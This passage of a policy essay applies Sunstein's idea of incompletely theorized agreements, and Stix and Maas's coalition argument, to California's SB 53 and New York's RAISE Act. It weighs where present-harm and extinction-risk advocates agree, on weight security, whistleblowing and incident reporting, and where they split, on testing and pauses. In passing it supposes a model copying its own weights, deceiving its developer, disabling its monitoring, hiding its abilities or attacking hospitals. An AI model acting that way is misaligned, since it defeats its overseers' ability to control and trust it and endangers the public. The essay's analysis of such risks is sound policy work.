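The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the principle behind it. When they can't agree on an abstract question, they turn to a more specific one. Sunstein thinks this makes society more stable and lets people with very different beliefs show one another respect.

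People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what it means in practice. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech as an example. SB 53 contains both kinds of agreement. The 15-day deadline is specific, and people can accept it for any reason. The requirement that a risk be "foreseeable and material" is abstract, so two legislators could vote for it while disagreeing about whether it includes extinction.

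Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021, before ChatGPT or any of these laws existed. They wanted researchers who worry about AI's current harms to cooperate with those focused on its long-term dangers. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support rules against AI-generated disinformation. The first group would want to protect today's elections, while the second would worry that a society that can't tell what is true will handle later dangers badly.

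Stix and Maas argue from history that a united community has more influence. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading nanotechnology researchers turned their field into a caricature, which Stix and Maas consider a missed opportunity to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, scientists who were united in opposing missile defenses helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. These are a few selected cases, and a united community can also be wrong.

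SB 53's mix of supporters looks a lot like such a coalition. Besides the labor and existential-risk groups already mentioned, it included the Service Employees International Union and a state oversight commission, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

### Where the reasons lead to the same measure

Security for model weights is the clearest case, because the same defenses can help stop terrorists from stealing the weights and a misaligned model from copying them elsewhere. Good security would also make a pause easier to enforce, since nobody can pause a stolen copy.

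Whistleblower protection probably appeals to an even wider group. A union may value it as a right at work, and a researcher may want it so they can report a model that deceives its developer. But agreement on a measure doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that New York's act doesn't address whistleblowers.

Both sets of critics also have an interest in broader incident reporting. People concerned with present harms want five deaths at a hospital to count, especially if the same thing is happening elsewhere. People concerned with extinction want a report when a model disables its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Both would benefit if the state required reports of smaller events, and the grouping rule that Gomez and colleagues designed would help both find patterns. Companies would object, and so would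 officials who would have to read many more reports.

The agreement is weaker where the law is vague. Stix and Maas warned that a careless compromise might settle on a principle too broad to guide action, such as responsible development. Gluck notes that neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test. Everyone can support "assessments" of catastrophic risk, but a biosecurity expert may have a virology exam in mind, while an alignment researcher may want months of work on whether the model is hiding its abilities.

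### Where the reasons pull apart

If a company can run only one of those tests, the virology exam would probably do more to prevent the next disaster with more than 50 casualties, because it measures a danger that experts understand fairly well. The work on hidden abilities may do more to prevent extinction, even though it will probably find nothing. As with the earlier choice between safeguards, SB 53 doesn't specify which aim comes first.

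Keeping a model private also does much more to prevent mass-casualty attacks than to prevent extinction. A terrorist can't ask a private model for help, but the company's employees can still use it to design its successor.

People disagree most sharply about pausing new frontier models. Someone concerned mainly with weapons might be content if the model refused dangerous requests and the company watched for suspicious users. Yudkowsky and Soares think no safeguard of that kind would be enough. A pause might do nothing for a person denied healthcare by a biased algorithm, because the insurer could keep using the same algorithm.

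But both groups of critics might support a law that stopped companies from building ever more general AI systems, which would be much stricter than SB 53. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose superhuman AI for very different reasons, and Gebru and Torres reject much of the worldview behind those reasons.

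Stix and Maas considered these agreements a stopgap and warned that one could break down suddenly when a new question came up. Newsom's proposed emergency shutdown could raise such a question. A union, a biosecurity expert and an advocate of a pause might all support switching off a model that had begun attacking hospitals. Once the developer had fixed the fault that let it attack, the union and the biosecurity expert might accept the company switching it back on. The advocate of a pause would want it kept off until someone could show that it would not attack anyone even if it could.
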